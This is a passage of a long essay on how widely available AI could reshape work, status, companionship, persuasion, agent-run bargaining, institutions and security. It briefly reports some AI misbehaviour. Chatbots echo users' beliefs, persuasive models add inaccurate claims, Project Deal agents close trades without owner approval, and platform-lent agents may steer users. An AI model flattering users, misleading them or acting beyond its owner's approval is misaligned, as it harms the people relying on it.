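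Familiar forms of protest would also become somewhat less effective. A boycott works only if the people taking part have money that a company wants. Blocking a road or a power line could still cause disruption, but better surveillance would make it easier to find the people responsible.

### What leverage people have in 2026

For now, most people in rich countries have all the traditional forms of leverage. Their governments are funded mainly by taxes on work and spending, and their armies are made up of people. Politicians also respond to threats to jobs, as the bipartisan bill to keep call centers in America shows. If companies put off expanding in the Philippines because Congress might pass new rules, American workers will have influenced those plans without winning a vote in Congress. The Filipino workers who might lose jobs as a result have no vote in American elections.

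People may not use this leverage in time if they think AI will mainly affect someone else. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. Opinions may have changed since then, as AI has improved a great deal. An accountant who demands protection only after AI has taken over her job can still vote and march, but she can no longer strike.

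## Status, relationships and shared beliefs

An accountant who loses her job to AI loses her pay and her power to strike, along with colleagues who wanted her opinion and a reason to be somewhere at nine o'clock. Some of this can happen while she still has the job. Her employer may keep paying her for years after clients have started checking her advice against an AI's.

### When a machine matches the expert

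Mathematicians are already going through this. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A few weeks earlier, three graduate students at MIT (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff) had published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results:

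| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The respondents' morale fell before their jobs disappeared, while they were still studying or working in mathematics. This was partly because they feared for their future income. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) mentions one who compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor.

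More than half of those asked said they would rather leave mathematics than only explain and tidy up proofs that AI had found. Money was only part of the reason. Some doubted that anyone would fund such work, but many had also chosen the field to understand a subject deeply or to create something beautiful. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that people can cross safely without ever touching the rock in the valley, so they never learn why the bridge has to be there.

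The survey also describes damage to mathematicians' relationships. One research group showed a visitor a problem it had struggled with for months, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work, and some supervisors tell students who come to them for help to ask the AI.

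These results may overstate the pessimism, because participation was voluntary and upset people had more reason to respond. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* notes that the sample doesn't represent all mathematicians. Only 8 percent of respondents had decided to change course. But they answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so the results may understate pessimism since then.

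Older mathematicians are often more cheerful about AI than younger ones. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming students to prominent professors, and found many of them optimistic. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) is thrilled by what the tools can do now but understands why students and researchers without tenure are "freaking out". A machine that proves theorems is easier to enjoy for a professor who already has a permanent job and a list of theorems than for a student who hoped to build a reputation by proving them.

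A profession can also change what it admires. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that mathematicians care less about who proved a result first and more about understanding, judgment and communication. Departments would hire people based partly on talks, discussions and oral exams, where it is harder to pass off an AI's work as one's own. This could work well while people are better than AI at explaining mathematics to each other. Superhuman AI would explain it better too, so mathematicians would then have to value a person's understanding for its own sake. Similarly, chess fans still admire human champions even though computers have beaten the best of them for decades, but most mathematical research has almost no spectators.

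### Losing work and losing a role

Unemployed people and retired people both have no job, so comparing them helps separate the loss of work from the loss of a respected role. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed people into retirement using German survey data from 1984 to 2009. Those who retired from a job were, on average, as satisfied with life afterwards as before. Long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied when they retired, although they had no job before or after. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, twice what newlyweds gain.

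Hetschko and colleagues explain this by society's expectation that healthy adults of working age have a job, which doesn't apply to pensioners. A jobless man of 64 who starts drawing a pension may spend his days as before, but he is no longer failing to do what others expect of him. In VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*, they add that retirement returned people's satisfaction to its level before they last lost a job. They conclude that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

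*Happiness, Work, and Identity* (2021), a later chapter by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, reports that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives but has little effect on their everyday feelings. This fits the explanation, because people may compare themselves with what they think they should be doing when they judge their whole lives, but they can enjoy lunch without making that comparison.

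Retirement also ends the search for work, and relief from that could explain some of the gain. Either way, the findings suggest that joblessness would hurt less in a society where nobody expected to have a job.

They also suggest that the transition could be harder than what follows it. If AI took a fifth of all jobs, four fifths of today's workers would still have jobs, and the rest would feel the full social pressure to work. A government could offer a displaced 58-year-old translator early retirement, which would give her a respectable role as well as an income, but it has no equally familiar role to offer a 26-year-old mathematician.

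### Good lives without paid work

Retired people are the best evidence that large numbers of people can live well without jobs, even if they aren't unusually rich or talented. Many spend twenty years gardening, traveling, looking after grandchildren or running the local choir, and in the German data their average satisfaction does not fall when they stop work.

Leisure classes show that people can also do serious work when they don't need the pay. Charles Darwin lived on family money and spent decades studying barnacles, earthworms and evolution. Many others of his class hunted and played cards, and there is no obvious reason to think they were less happy than the clerks who worked for them.

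Pensioners and gentlemen of leisure are imperfect guides to a world of superhuman AI. Pensioners can look back on a working life and can keep the status it gave them, as a retired judge does among her neighbors. Gentlemen of leisure ranked above people who had to work, a position not everyone can hold. Darwin, who was one of these gentlemen, also cared about being first, and he hurried to publish his theory after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him much the same one in 1858. With superhuman AI, an amateur like him could still study earthworms for pleasure but would have little hope of discovering anything before a machine did.

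People in a society where hardly anyone worked would have one advantage over unemployed people today, because their friends would be free too. An unemployed person who wants company on a weekday afternoon often finds that their friends are at work. Someone who now works 40 hours a week and commutes for five would gain 45 hours, and so would their friends. If each person spent even a fifth of that time with friends and family, that would add nine hours a week.

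### Competing for people's company

AI companions, tutors and advisers would compete for those hours. They are always available and need nothing in return. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

The largest of the controlled trials found small effects. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. In the study's regressions, loneliness fell by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, and socializing fell by an average of 0.02 on a scale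 from 0 to 5. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, something else, such as holidays or the season, could have caused these changes.

The random assignment allows a comparison between kinds of chatbot. For the same amount of use, people who spoke with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely than those who typed (by 0.03 to 0.04), and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own (by 0.03). Heavier users were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants decided how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

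*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked daily to Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks with a control group without a chatbot, who played word games. A summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in such a trial, with 183 people, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with others. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is reassuring only about large effects, because a trial with about 90 people in each group will more often than not fail to detect an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size would be several times larger than any difference in loneliness that Fang and colleagues found between kinds of chatbot.

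In a longer study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37 percent) again after about a year. Those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Together, these two links account for a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people with few friends may have turned to chatbots.

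None of these studies can show what happens when nearly everyone has an AI companion. Suppose Ana starts spending Friday evenings with an AI instead of with Ben. A trial might find Ana as happy as before, but it would not measure the effect on Ben, who has lost her company without ever using a chatbot. The studies also tested chatbots that were far from superhuman. A companion that had known someone for ten years and was funnier than all his friends might draw him away from them much more strongly.

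AI companions might also help lonely people. Roughly a third of people in industrialized countries are lonely, according to research that Fang and colleagues cite, and many of them have no time with friends for a companion to replace. A good companion could encourage a shy user to accept an invitation. A company that earns money from every minute of conversation would have little reason to build such a companion, but with many suppliers and open-weight models, people who wanted one could probably get it. However, the people who most needed the encouragement might choose a different kind of companion.

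### How well AI persuades

People who trust an AI adviser about their taxes and moods may also trust it about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked about it with an AI for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points more than in a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Around two fifths of the effect remained a month later.

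The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models became less accurate as they added more claims. When GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

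Rich companies won't be the only ones able to persuade people this way. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 versions of each reply, then used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. A small political party or a fraudster could use the same method.

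In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. They gave 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, time to prepare and cash prizes for doing well. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

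In each of these conversations a single persuader argued for one side, and the participants had agreed to take part. Rival campaigns with equally good AI might partly cancel each other out. Campaigns would first have to get voters to talk to their AI, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people outside a study would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion.

### Correcting beliefs and sharing them

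The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, especially on committed believers. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), personal conversations with AI have reduced such beliefs by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The paper links the larger reductions to relevant counterevidence, not to empathy or storytelling. A believer may have a dozen specific reasons, and an AI can answer each one without getting tired. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to theories about events still in progress.

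Research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues shows that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so people's beliefs will depend heavily on which AI they talk to. A single dominant owner might give everyone the same account of events, true or false. With many suppliers, no owner can mislead everybody, but people can pick an AI that agrees with them. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots tended to echo their users' beliefs rather than give truthful answers.

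People could also become better informed individually while having less knowledge in common. Suppose a town of a thousand people has to decide whether to build a bypass. If everyone reads the same local newspaper, they know what their neighbors have read. If each resident gets a different briefing from an AI adviser, they may all understand the bypass better, but they will spend much of the public meeting finding out what the others have heard. Honest advisers could reduce this problem by drawing on the same public records. It would be harder to address Kulveit and colleagues' concern that AI could come to create and spread culture by itself this way, because a town's stories and customs have no public record to check.

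So far, covert campaigns using AI have had trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel that featured copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. The campaign appears to have reached relatively few people.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October, both with mixed results. Russian operators set up a research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about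 a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. The most successful parts of these campaigns relied on the credibility of real researchers and news outlets, which AI alone could not supply.

This evidence covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and OpenAI has a much harder time detecting operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Still, the pattern is consistent with the experiments. AI persuades people well once they are listening, but strangers on the internet struggle to get people to listen. The companies behind popular assistants already have the attention of a billion people, so a slight slant in an assistant's everyday answers could matter more than large numbers of fake comments.

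### What abundance does not multiply

Human attention would stay scarce however much AI produced. On an island where machines supply everything, each of a thousand inhabitants might want to perform for an hour a week to an audience of a hundred. That would take 100,000 hours of listening a week, or 100 hours from each islander. Better machines could improve the staging and sound, but they couldn't give people more time to listen. Some performers might be satisfied with AI listeners.

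Places are scarce for a similar reason. Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses and a thousand families want one. The hundredth-richest family can pay $1 million and the next-richest can pay $900,000, so a house costs between $900,000 and $1 million. If every family becomes ten times richer, the price rises to between $9 million and $10 million, and the same 100 families live on the bay. Economists call goods like these houses positional goods, because what people can get depends on their position relative to others. As food, clothes and entertainment become almost free, people may spend more of their money and effort competing for positional goods.

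Rank is always scarce, since only one person can be first and anyone who moves up pushes someone else down. Today people can gain rank through work that benefits others, as surgeons and inventors do. If machines do the useful work, people may compete more through wealth, family, beauty or political loyalty, and much of that effort would help nobody. These rivalries could be bitter even among people who live in comfort.

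The optimistic reply is that people can create more ways to gain status. If a thousand people split into a hundred clubs of ten, each club can have its own champion. Retired people already live somewhat like this, and the best bowler in a village can enjoy her standing without caring who is the richest person in the country. Machines could also make some kinds of places less scarce by building new towns by the sea. But a new town doesn't have the old one's history or neighbors, and a club champion may enjoy her standing less if her children rank every club online.

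## Institutions and security when everyone has capable agents

Even in a richer society, some neighbors will want a quiet evening when others want to make noise, and they will have to fight, follow a rule or make a deal. Deals are often too much trouble. Economists call the costs of finding partners, bargaining and enforcing agreements transaction costs, and in 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why companies exist. A publisher could hire a different editor for every book, but each time it would have to find one, agree on a fee and check the work, so it employs one instead. Much of this work is mental, and AI agents could do it for very little money.

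In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect cheap agents to change which tasks companies do themselves and which they buy. An agent can hold hundreds of negotiations at once without tiring, or start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. People would also attempt things they now skip. Many who wouldn't spend an hour on the phone for a $10 refund would let an agent pursue it for a few cents.

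### A drummer and her neighbors

Suppose a drummer would give up an hour of evening practice for $15, and her neighbor, who has a new baby, would pay up to $25 for an hour of quiet. If he paid her $20, each would be $5 better off. But if negotiating the deal costs each of them $10 in time and embarrassment, they lose more than they gain. So he puts up with the noise, or he asks the city to ban drumming after eight, which would stop her from practicing even on evenings when he is away.

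Agents could settle the neighbors' dispute over her playing for a few cents every evening. When the neighbor was away, his agent would offer nothing and she would play. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines deals like this covering much of daily life. A delivery company could pay a "clean air fee" to send a truck down a street where a child has asthma, or use another route if that was cheaper. Ten thousand residents could bargain with a factory as one group, which today would take months to organize. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

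The result can depend on who starts with the right. So far the drummer may play unless her neighbor pays her to stop. If he had a right to quiet, she would have to offer him $25 to play, which is more than the practice is worth to her. The evening would be quiet either way, and only the payment would change. But if he had only $5 to spare, he would get quiet only if he started with the right to it, even though he would need it just as much. Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide who should start with which right, and would leave that to existing law and democratic politics.

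Bargaining is harder with many neighbors. Suppose the drummer wants to hold a party worth $300 to her. Nineteen households would accept $5 each, and one with a sick child would need $40. The party is worth holding, because compensating everyone would cost only $135. But if every household has to agree, any of them can pretend to need $150 to get more money.

Krier suggests that households form a club in which each privately enters the least it would accept and all receive the same price, so that no one gains by exaggerating. That price would have to be $40 to satisfy the family with the sick child, and the party wouldn't happen because twenty payments would come to $800. Paying each household its own price would let the party go ahead but would reward exaggeration again. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even two people who keep their true values private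 can't always reach a worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Faster agents couldn't overcome this limit without knowing what people really want, which raises privacy problems.

### Markets run by agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), their agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking anyone for approval, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

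The company also ran versions of the market in which some people got a weaker model without knowing it. The stronger model sold one broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker one sold it for $38. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

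Stronger models don't always get better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models from one family did better as both buyers and sellers. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covered 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of who gained than its strength. When models bargained with others of the same strength from the same developer, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Strength mattered more for avoiding losses. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, and the strongest never did.

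Krier proposes vouchers that would give everyone a decent basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. This would protect people from the worst contracts, and in small disputes a basic agent may be all anyone needs. But the vouchers wouldn't remove a richer opponent's advantage where more computing power produces a better result.

Agents also need some of the institutions that people need. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good, assigned it another to obtain, and let the agents barter. With 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half obtained their assigned good. A central planner helped slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, but these never came to be used as money, despite the models' knowledge of what money is for. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money, every agent obtained its assigned good.

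Enforcement also helps agents cooperate. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board on which each needed the other to pay for some of its moves. A player could promise to pay later and then break the promise. Letting the agents write enforceable contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Better models will probably be better at trading, but even a superhuman agent can't safely rely on a stranger's promise if the stranger loses nothing by breaking it.

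Marketplace design also matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft in which shopping agents tended to take the first offer they received. A fast answer gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer did. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Borrowed agents are convenient and well informed about the platform, but they may steer people toward whatever earns the platform the most.

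Some problems would remain even if bargaining were free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce spending on one another's products. Suppose each of a hundred firms would save $3 million by automating, but would cost every other firm $100,000 in lost sales. If all of them automate, each saves $3 million but loses $9.9 million in sales. Yet, as with the two companies tempted to stop reviewing their AI's decisions, each firm would still gain $3 million by staying out of an agreement not to automate. A contract that took effect only if all hundred signed would help, but the last firm to sign could demand a large payment.

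### Filters that stop working

Transaction costs can also be useful. Drafting a lawsuit used to take days of work or a lawyer's fee, which discouraged people with weak claims, but also many with good claims and no money. If an agent can draft one in minutes, the court has to find another way to separate weak claims from good ones.

US federal courts already show signs of this. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. People without lawyers long accounted for about 11 percent of cases, but that rose to 16.8 percent by fiscal 2025. The increase was concentrated in types of cases that need formulaic documents. A drop in the number of people hiring lawyers doesn't fully explain it. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3 percent between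 2019 and 2025, while self-represented cases rose by 62 percent.

The timing makes AI a plausible cause, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for AI-style writing in the complaints themselves. After allowing for the share that would have looked like AI before ChatGPT existed, he flagged 13.9 percent of complaints not written on a standard form. These cited more legal authorities and came disproportionately from first-time filers. AI seems to have helped some of these people get into court, but their complaints were more likely to be dismissed, and he found no sign that they won more often.

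Each case also takes more work. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases now include more motions, which judges have to read and opponents have to answer, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that one law firm that represents employers counted 49 percent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025.

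Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with simple software. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but an AI agent could word each one differently.

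Scientific journals also rely on effort as a filter. In a 2025 *Science* study, Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted at least a third more papers after they began using AI to write. Polished writing used to be a sign of a good paper, but among papers written with AI, the more elaborate ones were less likely to appear in a journal. Reviewers therefore have more to read and can no longer use polish as a shortcut for judging quality. Shahidi and colleagues note that employers have a similar problem with job applications, because a tailored cover letter no longer shows that the applicant wants that particular job.

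A small increase in demand can overwhelm an office that has no spare staff. Suppose a benefit office receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide only that many. If agents raise the number of claims to 1,300 a week, the backlog reaches 15,600 after a year, and a new applicant waits almost 16 weeks.

But the effort of applying is often a bad filter for benefits. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply, applications for disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of recipients fell by 16 percent. The difficulty had put off many people who qualified. Agents that filled in the forms would bring these people back, so part of the "overload" would be people claiming what the law already promises them.

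Institutions can replace effort as a deterrent with fees, proof of identity or AI review. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge for posts, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets site owners charge AI agents for visits. But fees deter the poor more than the rich, and would barely deter a well-funded campaign. Proof of identity would stop one student from posing as millions of people, but it would also make anonymous criticism harder. Institutions could also use AI to read what AI has written, but only if they are allowed to use it and know how.

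### Governments that fall behind

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, expects many institutions not to adapt in time. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he predicts that governments that adapt more slowly than society will break up or shrink to a few core tasks, and that private companies will take over much of the rest.

Hammond's argument extends Coase's theory of the firm to the state. Polluters and their neighbors could in principle negotiate over clean air, but taxing or regulating the polluters costs less than organizing millions of negotiations. The state does such jobs because doing them centrally has been cheaper. When technology changes those costs, the best size of government changes too. In an earlier part of the same series, Hammond cites research on the 19th-century United States, where railroads and the telegraph let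 politicians monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI could let regulators supervise far more than they do now. It could also let private companies, which usually adopt technology faster, do much of the supervising.

Hammond gives Uber as a small-scale example. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and passengers came to rely on an app's ratings instead of a public commission to keep bad drivers off the road. He expects something similar in other fields. AI-written lawsuits would swamp the courts, so more disputes would go to private AI arbitrators that can decide in an afternoon. AI accountants would make incomes too complicated for tax inspectors to follow. Families would leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighborhoods would buy their own drones and cameras. By the 2040s, in his scenario, the United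 States would be a failed state apart from a patchwork of well-run private towns.

New York's later history weakens the example. In 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars, and its taxi commission set minimum pay for their drivers. A government can regain some control of a market after losing it, at least if voters care and the companies need its streets. The 2040s scenario assumes that the US government hardly adapts for almost twenty years, even as its voters watch it fail. But the flood of lawsuits that Hammond put in the early 2030s may already have begun, since self-represented cases were rising by 2024.

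*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens and one too weak to protect them. AI could push a country out on either side, so governments losing authority to companies is only one of the dangers. Private surveillance can be oppressive too. The US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but that doesn't stop an employer from secretly running an AI lie detector on a job interview.

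*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people who foresee disaster underestimate how often markets and elections have steered free societies past predicted crises. The historical record supports this argument, but many of those corrections were slow. Britain's first large cotton mill opened in 1771, and Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833.

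*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why we might not have sixty years. If AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, people and institutions would have a tenth of the usual time to respond. The paper therefore recommends removing the rules that keep governments from using advanced AI, and doing so before the need is urgent.

A court or benefit office that gets ten times as many documents can't hire ten times as many clerks, but it could have AI sort the documents, check the citations and point out what is missing. Hammond sees Estonia, where people can do almost all official business online, as a model. In an interview summarized by Forethought, he describes its approach as "government-as-API", meaning that other software can use public services directly. A citizen's agent could then apply for a permit and get an answer in seconds.

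Speed can also multiply mistakes. In the 2010s Australia used an automated system to estimate whether people on benefits had been overpaid. It spread their yearly income evenly across the weeks, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work, and the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. The software was far simpler than today's AI, but a better model wouldn't have helped if the rule was unlawful. The safest tasks to start with are those where mistakes are easy to correct, such as approving clear claims, while anyone who is refused can ask a person to review the decision. Governments would also have to keep enough officials able to refuse an unlawful order (see the section on political power).

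### Attackers and defenders

Agents that can bargain and file lawsuits can also break into computers, so the effect of wide access on security depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI.

Defenders have to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one, but they can usually read their own code and search it first. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its makers use AI to find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker's AI has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, it has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten that remain. If the makers fix 99, the attacker's chance falls to 10 percent. Because the last few repairs make such a large difference, the defenders' advantage comes late. Wide access to strong AI is therefore most dangerous before defenders have fixed the old flaws, unless they get the AI first.

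After a flaw is found, every user still has to install the repair. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. This became a practical problem for a large part of the web in October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

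Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

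On balance, this was a success for the defenders. AI found the flaws for people who wanted to fix them, and the best-prepared organizations could protect themselves in the meantime, though this caused some problems for their visitors. However, five days is a short time, and a careful attacker who got in would keep it secret.

Hurried repairs can also do damage. The Associated Press reported that in November, after a series of outages, the US director of national intelligence blamed one at the National Security Agency on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the outages were connected or came from an attack. A bank that installs an update without testing it may break its own payment system, but if it spends two weeks testing, the flaw stays open to attackers during that time. Better AI could shorten the testing, which would help defenders more than attackers.

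Defenders do best where one software fix protects everyone and installs automatically, as on most phones. They do worst with old machines that nobody maintains, such as a clinic's ten-year-old scanner. Wide access to capable agents could help here, because the clinic's own agent could monitor the scanner and disconnect it from the internet if something looked wrong.

Diseases are much harder to defend against than software attacks. Companies developed Covid vaccines unusually quickly, within a year of the virus's identification, but health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people individually. If AI made it easy to design a dangerous virus, an attacker could copy the design in seconds, while defenders would still have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. This makes the case for giving everyone an AI that can find software flaws much stronger than the case for giving them one that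 can design pathogens.

### Two answers to cheap destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, and so far none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that a nuclear explosion had needed only glass, metal and a battery, in which case someone would have set one off no matter how many people refused to.

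Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if invention continues, humanity will at some point discover a technology that will almost certainly devastate it unless it changes how it governs itself. At present no state can reliably stop every small group from doing something forbidden, no authority can make all states cooperate, and a few people would like to cause mass destruction. Bostrom sees two ways to avoid devastation if the technology itself can't be stopped. One is policing good enough to prevent nearly every attack, perhaps with everyone wearing a device that an AI monitors. The other is strong global government, which would also be needed if a new weapon gave states an overwhelming reason to strike first. He says humanity might come to need these measures, and warns that they could produce a tyranny.

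In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make attacks fail, instead of slowing all technology or watching everyone. He calls this d/acc, or defensive acceleration. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill viruses indoors, early detection of new diseases in sewage, software that a computer has proved correct, and tools that help crowds check claims. These protect people without requiring an authority to decide who is dangerous. They also suit a world of many owners, because small communities with clean air and secure software have less need of a powerful protector.

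A calculation shows why both answers could work. If one person in ten million wants to cause a catastrophe and would try once given the means, a world where all eight billion people have the means would see 800 attempts.

| Chance of at least one success | Everyone has the means | 10,000 people have the means |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt succeeds 1 time in 100 | 99.97% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| An attempt succeeds 1 time in 100,000 | 0.8% | about 1 in 100 million |

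Bostrom's approach moves the world to the right in the table, by limiting who can try or by catching them first, while Buterin's moves it down. The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that nobody else steals or rediscovers the means. It also leaves out what the 10,000 people, or whoever guarded them, might do with their power over everyone else.

Buterin's answer is weak because people cannot make every threat easy to defend against. Filters help against airborne germs, but after eighty years there is still no good defense against a large nuclear attack. He partly accepts this, and in a 2025 follow-up he suggested adding a central emergency control to his decentralized plan. If the danger became acute, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only while three international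 bodies signed their approval every week. Any one of these bodies could therefore shut down all the chips, but none could keep them running on its own.

Krier reaches a similar compromise. He wants agents to bargain over noise and traffic, but says the state must forbid anything that could give one person the power to threaten civilization, because nobody can put a price on that. Defensive technology makes this compromise easier to keep, because it leaves fewer catastrophic threats for the state to watch. Governments would be unwise to build Bostrom's worldwide surveillance before anyone knows that a technology that dangerous exists, but they can start on air filters, vaccine factories and secure software now, because these would be worth having even if Bostrom is wrong.

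### Whether many owners stay many

If governments took Bostrom's worst case seriously, they might deliberately end distributed ownership of AI by putting the most powerful systems under one authority. Distributed ownership could also end because one developer outgrew the others.

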